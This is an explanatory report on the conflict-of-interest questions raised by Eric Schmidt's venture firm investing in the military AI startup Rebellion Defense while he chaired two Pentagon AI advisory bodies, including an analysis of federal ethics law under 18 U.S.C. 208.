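# Eric Schmidt's investment in Rebellion Defense and the conflict-of-interest questions

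## The investment, the company and Schmidt's two advisory posts

In the summer of 2019, Eric Schmidt's venture capital firm Innovation Endeavors, which he co-founded, invested in Rebellion Defense, a new Washington company that planned to sell artificial intelligence software to the US military. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also joined the company's board. He was then chairman of two bodies that urged the US government to adopt more AI, the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Critics call this a conflict of interest. They and Schmidt's defenders disagree about what the ethics rules required of him and whether Rebellion gained anything from the connection.

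Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and then served as executive chairman, first of Google and later of its parent company Alphabet, until January 2018. Alphabet (2019) announced in April of that year that he would leave its board when his term expired on June 19 and stay on as a technical adviser. That role lasted until February 2020, according to a CNET report carried in CBS News' *Eric Schmidt, Who Led Google to Dominance, Has Left Company*. So Schmidt still had a formal tie to Alphabet when the Rebellion deal went through, although some accounts treat June 2019 as the end of his ties to the company.

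Innovation Endeavors raises money from investors and buys stakes in young companies. According to InforCapital, a database of investment firms, Schmidt and Dror Berman founded the firm in 2010, and it often takes seats on the boards of companies it backs. It invests other people's money as well as Schmidt's, though the press tends to call it Schmidt's firm. Its third fund raised $333 million from 69 investors in 2018, according to *Innovation Endeavors*, a page of coverage on the firm by the Israeli newspaper Calcalist.

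### What the two bodies could decide

Both bodies gave advice and could not award contracts. A federal advisory committee is a group of outsiders that advises the US government under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It must announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records. Outside members often serve as special government employees, who work part-time or temporarily and are subject to only some of the government's ethics rules.

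Ash Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring private-sector methods and technology into the Pentagon. The department announced on March 2 of that year that Schmidt would lead the board (Reisinger, 2016, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation*). Carter and Schmidt then picked the other members together, according to Jonathan Guyer's article in *The American Prospect*, the most detailed account of Rebellion's beginnings.

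Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), members gave independent advice to the secretary and deputy secretary of defense, who "may act upon" it. The board later dropped "Advisory" from its name. Members were reimbursed for travel but not paid. Those from outside government served as special government employees, and all members were to give their best judgment "in a manner that is free from conflict of interest". The Department of Defense (2018) kept these terms when it renewed the charter, so they applied when the Rebellion investment was made.

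The Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* (2020), filed that April, ruled out advice on individual procurements and barred the Pentagon from giving the board any task that would put a member in the position of a contracting official. The 2016 charter also limited the board to advice but had no such clause.

That advice was still influential. FedScoop's *Eric Schmidt and other founding Defense Innovation Board members depart* credits the board with helping to create a new model for acquiring software and the Pentagon's ethics principles for AI, which Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted almost in full. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Guyer that Schmidt was "a mentor to us". The board could not choose a supplier, but it could help to enlarge the market in which suppliers like Rebellion competed,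 and much of the ethics argument depends on that distinction.

Schmidt's term ended on September 15, 2020, when Mark Sirangelo, a former aerospace executive, took over as chair (Doubleday, 2020, *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon’s Defense Innovation Board*). The Defense Innovation Board no longer exists under that name. In January 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the War Department, ordered its merger with the older Defense Science Board (War Department, 2026).

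Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a temporary body in the annual defense bill of 2018, to produce reports and recommendations on the national security uses of AI. Members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 commissioners (White House signing statement, 2018). The commission reported to Congress and the president, and it had no more power over purchasing than the board had.

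At first, it was disputed whether the commission counted as a federal advisory committee. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, sued in 2019 to open up the commission's work, and its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) lists Schmidt as a defendant in his capacity as chairman. EPIC won in June 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) that the commission was subject to both the advisory committee law and the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020), the commission now had to give notice of its meetings, hold them in public and make its records available. FedScoop reported that it filed a charter as an advisory committee soon afterward. For most of the first year after the Rebellion investment, therefore,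 outsiders could watch the board's public meetings but not the commission's meetings.

### Rebellion Defense and its pitch

The founders modeled Rebellion on the Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon unit that brought in software specialists from private companies for short tours of duty. Carter had hired Chris Lynch, a Seattle entrepreneur, to start the unit in 2015. Under Lynch, it ran programs that invited outside hackers to find flaws in military systems, and it helped launch JEDI, a $10 billion plan to put the Pentagon's computing on a single cloud. A plaque on its door read "Rebel Alliance", and the company's name continues the *Star Wars* reference. Schmidt admired the unit early on. He told Congress in April 2018 that it should grow to hundreds of people, Guyer reports.

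Lynch left the Pentagon in April 2019. *Rebellion Defense*, the company's profile on the recruitment site Built In, gives July 2019 as the founding date and names two co-founders: Nicole Camarillo, who came from US Army Cyber Command, and Oliver Lewis, a former deputy director of the UK Government Digital Service. Camarillo still held her Army post while she, Lewis and Lynch were raising money, and their slides for investors advertised "her present leadership role" there.

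Lynch was vague in public about what the company would sell. In a September 2019 interview for Defense One's *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley*, he mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and tools for processing very large datasets. He was clearer about the business model, saying Rebellion would fund its own product development, treat defense as its main business and possibly sell to commercial customers later.

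The slides, which Guyer describes, were more specific and much bolder. They proposed three laboratories: one to apply AI to military and police work, one to protect large data systems, and one to build the ultimate antivirus system. They called the company "a modern day Manhattan Project" and summed up the plan as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven.'"

In 2017, Google won a $17 million contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to search drone footage for potential targets. About a dozen Google employees resigned in protest the following year. "Unconstrained" most likely meant free of that kind of revolt, since Rebellion would hire only engineers who had chosen to do military work. Schmidt, who has said he played no part in winning the Google contract, similarly predicted that founders would start technology companies "more in alignment with the mission and values of the military".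 Rebellion later took on a contract linked to Maven, according to a *Forbes* report cited in Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation* (2021). Lynch declined to discuss customers.

One venture capitalist told Guyer anonymously that the pitch was weak because it offered no new product, only the founders' knowledge of Pentagon contracting and their relationships with senior officers. The slides lend this some support, since they described the team's recent experience of the Pentagon and Congress as a "substantial head start" over other startups. Early recruits brought similar experience and relationships. Bob Daigle had just run the Pentagon office that evaluates the cost of programs, Tony Ierardi had just retired as a lieutenant general on the Joint Staff, and Carter himself became an adviser. Rebellion thus had plenty of Pentagon connections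 that did not depend on Schmidt, which makes it harder to isolate what he added.

### Who put in the money

Guyer says Rebellion raised $63 million in 2019, $13 million more than the founders had hoped for. Lynch told Defense One that Venrock and Innovation Endeavors led the round together. Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, and James Murdoch's investment company, Lupa Systems, also took part. A 2020 profile on GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, also lists Kleiner Perkins as a backer.

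The second round came two years later. Axios' *Rebellion Defense raises $150 million at $1 billion valuation* (2021) broke the news on September 15. According to FedScoop's *Rebellion Defense military tech startup valued at $1B*, Insight Partners and Venrock led the round, and Innovation Endeavors, Declaration Partners and Lupa Systems also invested. Nextgov put the value of the whole company at $1.15 billion. Innovation Endeavors had co-led the first round but did not lead the second.

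The $63 million and the $150 million are totals for all investors, though some accounts wrongly credit one sum or the other to Schmidt or his firm alone. The firm's share is not public. Neither Guyer nor Defense One gives a figure for its share of the first round, and neither FedScoop nor Nextgov gives one for the second. A private company that sells shares to investors normally files a Form D notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the form lists the total sold and the number of investors, not what each one paid. InforCapital puts the firm's typical first investment at between $1 million and $15 million. If the Rebellion stake fell in that range, it made up at most about a quarter of the 2019 money, but a firm that co-leads a round may well pay more than usual.

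It is also unclear whether Schmidt invested personally. *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, says he "individually invested" in Rebellion but cites no document for this. GeekWire and Defense One both list him by name among the backers, which could be shorthand for his firm. When Lynch described the investors to Defense One, he named Innovation Endeavors as a co-lead and Schmidt only as a director. The company's profile on Built In includes "Innovation Endeavors (via Eric Schmidt)" in a list that pairs each venture firm with a person. The better evidence therefore suggests that the firm invested, but it does not exclude a separate personal investment, which a list of venture firms would not show. Either way, as a founding partner of Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt presumably stood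 to gain if Rebellion did well, though how much is unknown.

### How long the roles overlapped

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2016 | The Pentagon announces Schmidt as head of the Defense Innovation Board | Reisinger |
| 2018 | Congress creates the AI commission; Schmidt becomes its first chairman (month uncertain) | Tech Transparency Project |
| June 19, 2019 | Schmidt's term on Alphabet's board ends; he stays on as an adviser | Alphabet |
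| July 2019 | Innovation Endeavors invests in Rebellion | Guyer |
| September 2019 | Lynch names Schmidt as a Rebellion director | Defense One |
| February 2020 | Schmidt's advisory role at Alphabet ends | CBS News |
| September 15, 2020 | Schmidt's term on the Defense Innovation Board ends | Doubleday |
| September 15, 2021 | News of Rebellion's second round | Axios |
| October 2021 | The AI commission closes | FedScoop |

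The July date for the investment comes from Guyer, who places it a month after Schmidt left Alphabet's board. Lynch's interview confirms that the deal was done by September. Counting from July, Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board for about 14 months while his firm held a stake in Rebellion, and the AI commission for about 27 months. Counting from September, the overlaps are 12 and 25 months. It is uncertain when he became the commission's chair, but this probably doesn't affect these figures. The Tech Transparency Project dates it to 2018, and Schmidt already listed both bodies among his commitments in posts of April 30, 2019, quoted in Benzinga's *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt, Diane Greene To Leave Board This June* (2019).

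He was active on the board in those months. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB Public Meeting Minutes* (2019) and *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) list him as a voting member in attendance on October 31, 2019, and March 5, 2020. Rebellion was open about the post. Guyer found that the company's website showed Schmidt's photograph with a link to his Defense Innovation Board profile instead of a biography.

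Schmidt remained on Rebellion's board after both government posts ended. InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, still listed him as a director in January 2023. When Innovation Endeavors put more money into Rebellion in the second financing round, he had been off the Defense Innovation Board for a year but still chaired the AI commission, which had about a month left to run.

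## What critics charged and how Schmidt's side answered

Before Rebellion existed, people inside the Pentagon were already complaining that Schmidt mixed business with his Pentagon advice. Those complaints concerned Google. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation by ProPublica and *Fortune*, made them public in August 2019, a few weeks after the Rebellion deal.

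Roma Laster, a former Marine, was the official responsible for keeping the Defense Innovation Board's members within the ethics rules. At one briefing, Schmidt learned that Amazon handled the cloud computing for a data project and asked whether the staff had considered other providers. Google also sold cloud services, and Laster flagged the question in a memo as a "point of concern". She also worried about an order from Jim Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, that let board members travel anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. Three members had ties to Google and two to United Technologies, a large defense contractor. According to her grievance, when Laster asked how to apply the order, Schmidt threatened to go over her head, and her boss told her that Schmidt "was a billionaire and would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". The Pentagon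 removed her from the board in November 2017 and denied the grievance.

The Pentagon told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt had the same privileges under Mattis as under Carter. Mattis's former press secretary said all board members had full access because they needed it to do their job. The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020) quotes Josh Marcuse, the board's former executive director, calling Schmidt "scrupulous and diligent" about conflicts of interest, though Marcuse worked for Google by then.

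Project Maven added to the suspicion. Google won its Maven contract about a year after Schmidt toured a drone base where dozens of people were watching video feeds. Schmidt told The New York Times that he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue the project, but he denied any part in choosing Google. In *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt for The Wire China, Northrop (2022) found no evidence that Google got preferential treatment because of him.

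The critics later said much the same about Rebellion. Defense was its main business, whereas losing the Maven contract would hardly have affected Google.

### Advice to buy more AI

The central charge, published in Guyer's early 2021 investigation, was that Schmidt, in his official posts, urged the military and intelligence agencies to adopt more machine learning while he invested in startups that sold it to them. John Davisson, senior counsel at EPIC, told Guyer that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to want agencies to adopt AI aggressively.

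Kate Kaye widened the charge in an October 2022 report for Protocol, a technology news site. Senator Elizabeth Warren relied heavily on Kaye's findings in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin (Warren 2022). Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, and Innovation Endeavors had backed several that won federal contracts, some of them while he chaired the two bodies. One was Rebellion, and another was Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt still led the AI commission.

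The Defense Innovation Board's advice only modestly supports this charge. The board's best-known AI advice after July 2019 was a set of ethics principles, which Breaking Defense (2019) described as a call for ethical military AI. The principles may have made AI easier to buy by giving nervous commanders a standard to point to, but they concern how the military should use AI, not how much to buy. Schmidt himself went further in August 2020, while he still chaired the board, when he told an online think tank event that the government had to spend more on AI research or risk losing its lead to China, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Fortune*.

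The AI commission (NSCAI) repeatedly asked for money. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), it said it would publish advice every quarter instead of waiting for its final report, partly because of that year's budget timetable. In March 2020, it advised doubling non-defense AI research funding to $2 billion for the next fiscal year. In its *Quarter 2 Recommendations* (2020) that July, it called for a shared software repository, a data catalog and broader funding powers for military laboratories to support the Pentagon's own research. In its interim report that fall, it proposed a technology council led by the White House.

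NSCAI's *Final Report* of March 2021 contained the largest sums. It called for $40 billion in government spending as a "modest down payment", with hundreds of billions to follow, according to The Washington Times (2021). Critics most often quote its figure of $32 billion a year for AI research by 2026, which Warren cited as evidence that the commission's advice could direct funds to Schmidt and his partners. But the *Final Report* specifies that this money was for *non-defense* research, so little of it would go to a company selling software to the military.

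Other parts of the report better support the critics' case. The commission wanted the Pentagon to raise its spending on AI research and development from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). The commission also advised the government to strengthen American companies by "creating markets for AI". SparkGov's *Key Takeaways From the NSCAI’s Final Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the commission as saying the Pentagon should embrace proven commercial AI, although the benefits listed there are mostly administrative, such as saving labor.

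The advice closest to Rebellion's business is in a draft of the report. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSCAI recommends AI infrastructure adoption by 2025 to support C2 programs*, the draft warned that delays in building AI infrastructure would hurt the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders across the services. Rebellion had won a place on the Air Force's part of that plan in November 2020. But even this advice would have helped dozens of suppliers, and none of it mentioned Rebellion.

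### Access and standing

Schmidt's posts also gave him access to people and plans that most companies never see. He visited about 100 military bases as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board. Bandler and colleagues described meetings on his travels that no other company could attend, and three current and former officials told them such access was unheard of for executives or directors of firms that sell to the government. A startup could use such knowledge to plan its first products.

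The AI commission gathered similar information. One of its working groups met to learn about the armed services' "current initiatives and investment priorities", according to NSCAI's *Working Group Summaries of Conclusions* (2020). It is unclear whether Schmidt attended. Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, chaired the group, so at least one other company that wanted Pentagon business had the same opportunity, which ordinary bidders lacked.

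Timing weakens the access charge, because the most detailed evidence dates from 2016 and 2017, when Schmidt's company was Google. Neither Guyer nor Warren identifies a briefing after July 2019 that helped Rebellion. Guyer reports that Schmidt would drop by Rebellion's office to chat. Those visits gave him the chance to pass on what he had heard, but they don't show that he did.

The charge that Schmidt's government posts lent Rebellion credibility rests on a link from his photograph on the company's website to his Defense Innovation Board profile. Guyer took the link to suggest that there was "no firewall" between his public and private work. The link's existence is hard to dispute, since Rebellion put it on its own site. But Guyer does not say whether Schmidt approved it, and it is hard to know how much it mattered, since Pentagon officials who bought AI probably already knew who he was.

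### What the public could see

Davisson also objected to the secrecy, telling The New York Times in May 2020 that there was no public disclosure of what Schmidt had told the AI commission about his business interests. Winters (2022) reports in *Playing Both Sides*, an article on EPIC's website, that when EPIC later obtained commission records, the government withheld Schmidt's entire 38-page financial disclosure. Warren made a similar point, citing a CNBC report about Schmidt's personal investment in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. Schmidt had disclosed the stake to the government, but no one publicly connected it to his advisory work until 2022.

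Schmidt's tie to Rebellion was public by August 2019, when Bandler and colleagues reported that he was a director. Lynch reported it again the next month. But the public could not see how much Schmidt stood to gain from the company, or whether he had recused himself from any matter because of it.

The New York Times reported that Schmidt invested in Rebellion a month after leaving Google, and that his venture firm "later put more money into the company". If so, he had invested his own money as well as having an interest through the fund. The article gives no amounts, and its order of events is hard to reconcile with Lynch's September 2019 statement that Innovation Endeavors had co-led the first round. Still, Schmidt gave the newspaper an interview for the article, which makes a personal investment more likely than the other accounts suggest.

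The complaint continued after Schmidt had left both bodies. In December 2022, *The Atlantic* ran an article by Schmidt and Robert Work, the AI commission's former vice chair, on using AI to help restore American military superiority. Responsible Statecraft (2022), a foreign policy site, criticized the magazine for not telling readers about a potential conflict of interest involving Innovation Endeavors.

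### Warren's questions to the Pentagon

Warren sent her letter on December 13, 2022, more than a year after the AI commission closed. She wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", but she addressed her questions to the Defense Department, which she said may not have properly applied the conflict rules for advisory committees.

Several of Warren's ten questions bore directly on the Rebellion case. She asked whether the Pentagon had given Schmidt any waivers, meaning written permission to take part in a matter despite a financial interest. She also asked whether it had told members of either body to sell investments or required any advisory board members to stay out of meetings. Another question was whether it had received information about Innovation Endeavors' stakes in current or prospective contractors, which included Rebellion. Finally, she asked whether it had referred any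 concerns to ethics officials or the inspector general, and whether anyone besides Laster had complained.

Senator Elizabeth Warren gave Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin until January 17, 2023, to respond (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest*, 2022). It is unclear whether he did.

### Schmidt's denials and the commission's safeguards

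Schmidt and Lynch gave their most specific answers in 2020. Schmidt told The New York Times that he had not pushed the Defense Department to buy Rebellion's technology, and Lynch said Schmidt advised the company only on hiring and growth. Schmidt said of conflicts in general, "Everybody is rule-bound at the Pentagon, and we are too."

His representatives were vaguer two years later. One told Northrop that his "charitable efforts" met all legal and ethical requirements, which did not answer the question about his investments. In a further statement, his representatives complained that critics with "negative agendas" too often attack executives who volunteer their time and follow all the conflict rules. However, Northrop found no evidence that any company Schmidt had invested in received special treatment from the government.

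Work told Guyer that members of the AI commission watched for conflicts at their meetings and kept the conversation away from "particular commercial interests". A commission spokesperson also answered a smaller complaint about the commission's use of Gmail and Google Drive, saying that staff had chosen Google's federally approved software without any input from Schmidt.

After the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that continued its work. A spokesperson for the project told Northrop that commissioners had generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts, and that they would recuse themselves if they believed they had a conflict.

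If accurate, these accounts are a good defense, since advising the government to use more AI is quite different from advising it on a contract that Rebellion wanted. But they come from people close to Schmidt, including Work, who had joined the new nonprofit's board of advisers by 2022. The safeguard they describe also depended heavily on commissioners noticing their own conflicts, and neither Work nor the spokesperson gave an example of Schmidt stepping aside.

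Schmidt acknowledged one conflict in public. At a commission conference in November 2019, he moderated a panel with General Shanahan and Kent Walker, a senior Google executive. He joked that he was probably the only person in the world who worked "with, and for, both of them", and said he wanted to disclose his conflict at the start. According to Guyer, he then asked both men to explain how Project Maven had been more successful than the press reported. Neither Guyer nor Northrop mentions him telling the audience about Rebellion. He had already joined the company's board, and it had pitched itself to investors as an unconstrained version of Maven.

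### The case for advisers from industry

Schmidt's defenders also argue that such panels exist to bring in people like him. The nonprofit's spokesperson told Northrop that governments seek outside advice to fill gaps in their own knowledge, and that much of the knowledge they lack about AI is in companies. Carter had to persuade Schmidt to join the Defense Innovation Board. Schmidt told The New York Times that he first declined because he was busy and had no military background.

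Other members of the AI commission also had business interests. Catz ran Oracle. VentureBeat's *Tech leaders highlight military AI and 5G investments* lists Andy Jassy (then head of Amazon's cloud business), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief science officer) and Andrew Moore (head of AI at Google Cloud) among the other commissioners, and notes that their recommendations could affect their own businesses. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former Pentagon official, told Northrop that the government could not "hermetically seal" itself off from private interests. He wanted careful rules, but not ones so strict that they drove Schmidt away.

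EPIC sees the same membership list as evidence of the problem. Davisson told Northrop that industry recommendations were welcome but that "the industry has been steering the ship". But some critics had interests of their own. Ken Glueck, who in Guyer's article questioned Rebellion's presence on the Biden transition team, was an executive at Oracle, whose chief executive sat on the commission.

The comparison with other commissioners defends the commission better than it defends Schmidt. Anyone could see from Jassy's job title that he had an interest in selling cloud computing. Schmidt was best known as the former head of Google, and the public could not have learned about his stakes in young defense companies from his title as chairman. An adviser who invests in private startups therefore needs to disclose more than an adviser whose employer is well known.

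### How much the advice mattered

Another reply is that the two bodies only gave advice. The nonprofit's spokesperson told Northrop that any change in law or policy was "ultimately the responsibility" of Congress or the executive branch. Schmidt also could not write the AI commission's advice alone, because its members reached consensus on the final report, according to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*. Officials were free to ignore him, and The New York Times reported in May 2020 that the Pentagon had adopted few of the recommendations he had helped produce.

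By 2022, Congress had passed 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission, Northrop reported. The commission had made this easy by supplying draft bills and executive orders, and it boasted on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, according to Winters. Schmidt said it had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion", a remark Warren quotes from CNBC. The commission's members can't credibly claim this influence and also say that their advice had little effect.

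In response to the charge of secrecy, the commission pointed to its record of five public sessions, about 15 hours of streamed deliberations and more than 2,500 pages of released material, all listed in the preface to the NSCAI report. EPIC replies that it had to sue to get much of this. Davisson told Northrop that the commission had been unusually aggressive in working "behind closed doors". The New York Times reported that most of the hundreds of pages released by May 2020 did not involve Schmidt or his businesses, so the documents did not help EPIC's case against him much.

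### Schmidt's reasons

Schmidt explained his defense work by saying that the military was "stuck in software in the 1980s". At an air base in Qatar in 2016, he found officers spending eight hours planning refueling flights on a whiteboard. He told The New York Times that he wanted as many software companies as possible to supply the military, with everything from email to weapons systems. After the Maven revolt, this meant relying on new companies like Rebellion.

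Schmidt also held these views before he had a stake in Rebellion. At a private lunch in June 2017, he warned Mattis that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months, according to Bandler and colleagues. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who worked with Schmidt on China policy, told Northrop that Schmidt was "100 percent sincere". The Rebellion investment is therefore unlikely to have shaped his views. But he already had a fortune in Google stock, and still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet shares in 2020, so the timeline doesn't show that his advice was ever free of financial interest. Conflict-of-interest rules don't depend on sincerity, because a person can believe in a policy and also profit from it.

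Several of the people and organizations best placed to settle the matter would not discuss it. Schmidt declined interviews with Guyer and with Bandler and colleagues, and Rebellion would not comment on the record to Guyer. Google and the Defense Department declined to discuss Schmidt's work with The New York Times. Laster told Northrop that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from commenting.

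Nobody disputes that Schmidt held the government posts and the Rebellion board seat at the same time. The factual disagreement is over whether he took part, without permission, in any government business specific enough to affect Rebellion, and whether Rebellion won contracts or obtained useful information that it would not have without him.

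## What the ethics rules required and what was disclosed

Federal law did not forbid Schmidt to invest in a military contractor while he advised the military. No government-wide statute bans federal employees from holding any particular investment, but the law limits the official work they can do while they hold it. The main limit is 18 U.S.C. § 208, a criminal statute that applies to special government employees as well as full-time officials.

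Section 208 bars an official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. The ban applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). In that case, he must recuse himself unless he has a written waiver or a regulatory exemption applies. Warren put the maximum penalties at five years in prison or a civil fine of $110,107 for each violation.

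The statute covered Schmidt in both posts. The Defense Innovation Board's charters made its outside members special government employees. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, he had the same status at the AI commission, and Warren wrote that the Pentagon gives that status to all its committee members. The basic prohibition is the same for ordinary government employees, so it hardly depends on his exact status.

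### How the statute works

An adviser can violate section 208 without deciding anything, so the reply that Schmidt's two bodies only gave advice is not a defense under that law. The statute covers participation through "recommendation" and "the rendering of advice." Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), participation can be substantial even if it does not determine the outcome, though knowing about a matter or handling a side issue is not enough.

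A financial interest under section 208 is a potential gain or loss of any size. An official must also count the interests of his spouse, minor children and general partners, and those of any organization he serves as a director. Schmidt was a Rebellion director, so Rebellion's interests counted as his own. It is unclear how large his stake was or whether he invested personally, but section 208 could apply to him either way.

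It is usually harder to tell whether something is a particular matter. The term covers government action focused on specific people or companies, or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them, but not broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. A regulation that applies only to meatpacking companies is a particular matter, but a safety rule for every employer in the country is not. A sweeping health care bill is also too broad to count, but work on a section of it that limits drug prices does count, because that section focuses on pharmaceutical companies.

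The effect on the official's financial interest is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss. The effect is predictable if there is a real, not speculative, possibility that it will occur. An effect does not meet the test if it depends on a chain of uncertain events or reaches a company only through the general economy.

### Exemptions and waivers

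Special government employees on federal advisory committees get an extra exemption, which the Department of Health and Human Services describes as the most significant one available to them. It lets them work on matters that affect their outside employer, provided the matter involves no specific parties and affects the employer only as part of a class. For example, a chemist at a drug company can help write standards for vaccine trials even though the company is developing a vaccine.

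The exemption covers employment but not investments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives the example of an engineer at a large defense contractor who sits on a Pentagon committee planning the next generation of laser-guided missiles. The engineer owns $20,000 of the contractor's stock. He may not work on committee matters affecting the company unless he gets a waiver or qualifies for a separate exemption for small stockholdings.

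The exemption for small stockholdings would not have helped Schmidt, because it covers only publicly traded stock and Rebellion was a private company. It allows up to $15,000 of stock in one affected company when the matter involves specific parties, and up to $25,000 when it does not. Another exemption covers diversified mutual funds, but only registered ones, and venture capital funds are not normally registered. The exemption for an adviser's outside employment would arguably cover a board seat, but it would not cover the adviser's stake in the company.

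That leaves two kinds of waiver. For an ordinary waiver, the official who appointed the adviser must find that his financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. For a committee waiver, the official reviews the adviser's financial disclosure report and certifies that the government's need for his services outweighs the potential conflict. The official may consider how unusual the adviser's qualifications are, how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without the conflict, and how large the interest is compared with his other assets. Schmidt could plausibly have qualified for either waiver, since his Rebellion stake was probably a tiny part of his fortune.

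The employment exemption and the committee waiver exist only for members of federal advisory committees. The AI commission denied that it was one until it lost in court in June 2020, so it could not consistently have relied on either. It could still have used an ordinary waiver, but it is unclear who would have signed it. Whoever appoints a member normally has the power to grant a waiver, and members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners.

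### A worked example

Suppose the chair of a federal advisory committee sits on the board of a private AI contractor, owns part of it, and has no waiver.

She first urges the government to double its spending on AI research. Section 208 does not prohibit this, although she is clearly taking part and her company might gain. The money could go to universities, national laboratories, chipmakers and thousands of other companies, so this is broad policy and not a particular matter. The regulations treat a decision to spend more on prosecuting white-collar crime the same way. Any gain to her company is also remote, because Congress would have to provide the money, an agency would have to design a program and her company would have to win the work.

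Next, the Pentagon asks her to advise on the requirements for a program that only four software companies, including hers, could supply. Nobody has bid yet and the Pentagon has named no companies. But she must recuse herself because the four are an identifiable class and each has a real chance of winning the work. In a similar example in the regulations, an official on leave from a university may not help develop a grant program for jet propulsion research. Any university can apply, but his is one of only two or three likely to receive a grant.

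Finally, the Pentagon considers awarding a contract to her company and asks for her view. The statute lists contracts as particular matters, and her company would be a party to this one. Section 208 forbids her to advise on the award even if her advice is sound, the contract is small or officials ignore her. The Defense Innovation Board's *Charter* (2020) separately barred the Pentagon from assigning such work to that board.

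A separate rule on appearances covers some situations that section 208 misses. An official should stay out of a matter if a reasonable person would question his impartiality, for example because a business partner is a party to it. His reputation for honesty is irrelevant. But the rule mainly covers matters involving specific parties, so the chair could probably still lawfully recommend doubling research spending, even though the policy could make her richer. Warren could likewise call Schmidt's position "a clear conflict of interest" without showing that he had broken the law.

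### Where Schmidt's advice falls

Most of the AI commission's spending advice resembles the chair's first recommendation. The proposed $32 billion a year for non-defense research clearly does, and the larger Pentagon research budget probably does too.

The draft advice on AI infrastructure for linking sensors and commanders is harder to classify, because Rebellion already had a place on the Air Force's part of that plan. Dozens of other suppliers also stood to benefit, but a whole industry can still be an identifiable class, as the meatpacking example shows. However, the potential suppliers of AI infrastructure were a diverse group that included cloud companies, chipmakers and traditional weapons makers, and the advice was several steps removed from any payment to Rebellion. The advice was probably broad policy, though a cautious ethics lawyer might have told Schmidt to stay out of the discussion.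 No public legal opinion addresses the point.

Two other commissioners, Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon, presumably owned far more than $25,000 of their employers' stock, so neither the employment exemption nor the stock exemption would have been enough for them. Unless they had waivers, the commission's ethics advisers probably considered most of its work too broad for section 208 to apply. Robert Work's account of how members avoided discussing particular companies' interests is consistent with that interpretation.

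### What Schmidt disclosed, and to whom

Part-time government advisers normally report their finances on OGE Form 450, which is confidential, unlike the public report that senior full-time officials file. Ethics officials use the form to identify matters an adviser should avoid, but outsiders cannot check whether they do this well. Filers list their assets but not what they are worth, so even a published form might not have shown how much Schmidt stood to gain from Rebellion.

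Each AI commissioner submitted a disclosure. According to Guyer, most were 7 to 11 pages long, while Schmidt's, which the government withheld from EPIC, was 38. The length suggests that ethics officials had an unusually large number of holdings to check, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

It is unclear whether those 38 pages mentioned Rebellion. Winters describes the filing as the one Schmidt had when he joined the commission. He had joined by April 2019, about three months before his firm invested. If Winters has the timing right, the investment could have appeared only in a later filing or an update, and none is public. Schmidt did disclose at least one private investment of this kind, his stake in Beacon.

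There is also no public record of Schmidt recusing himself from anything because of Rebellion. This is weak evidence that he did not, because an official can generally recuse himself by not taking part, without writing anything down. However, the Pentagon's guide, which Warren quotes, requires committee members to sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that could affect their reported interests. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance & Disqualification Statement* (2025) shows that the department still uses such a document. Schmidt therefore probably signed one for the Defense Innovation Board. It would be worth seeing, particularly if he updated it after July 2019.

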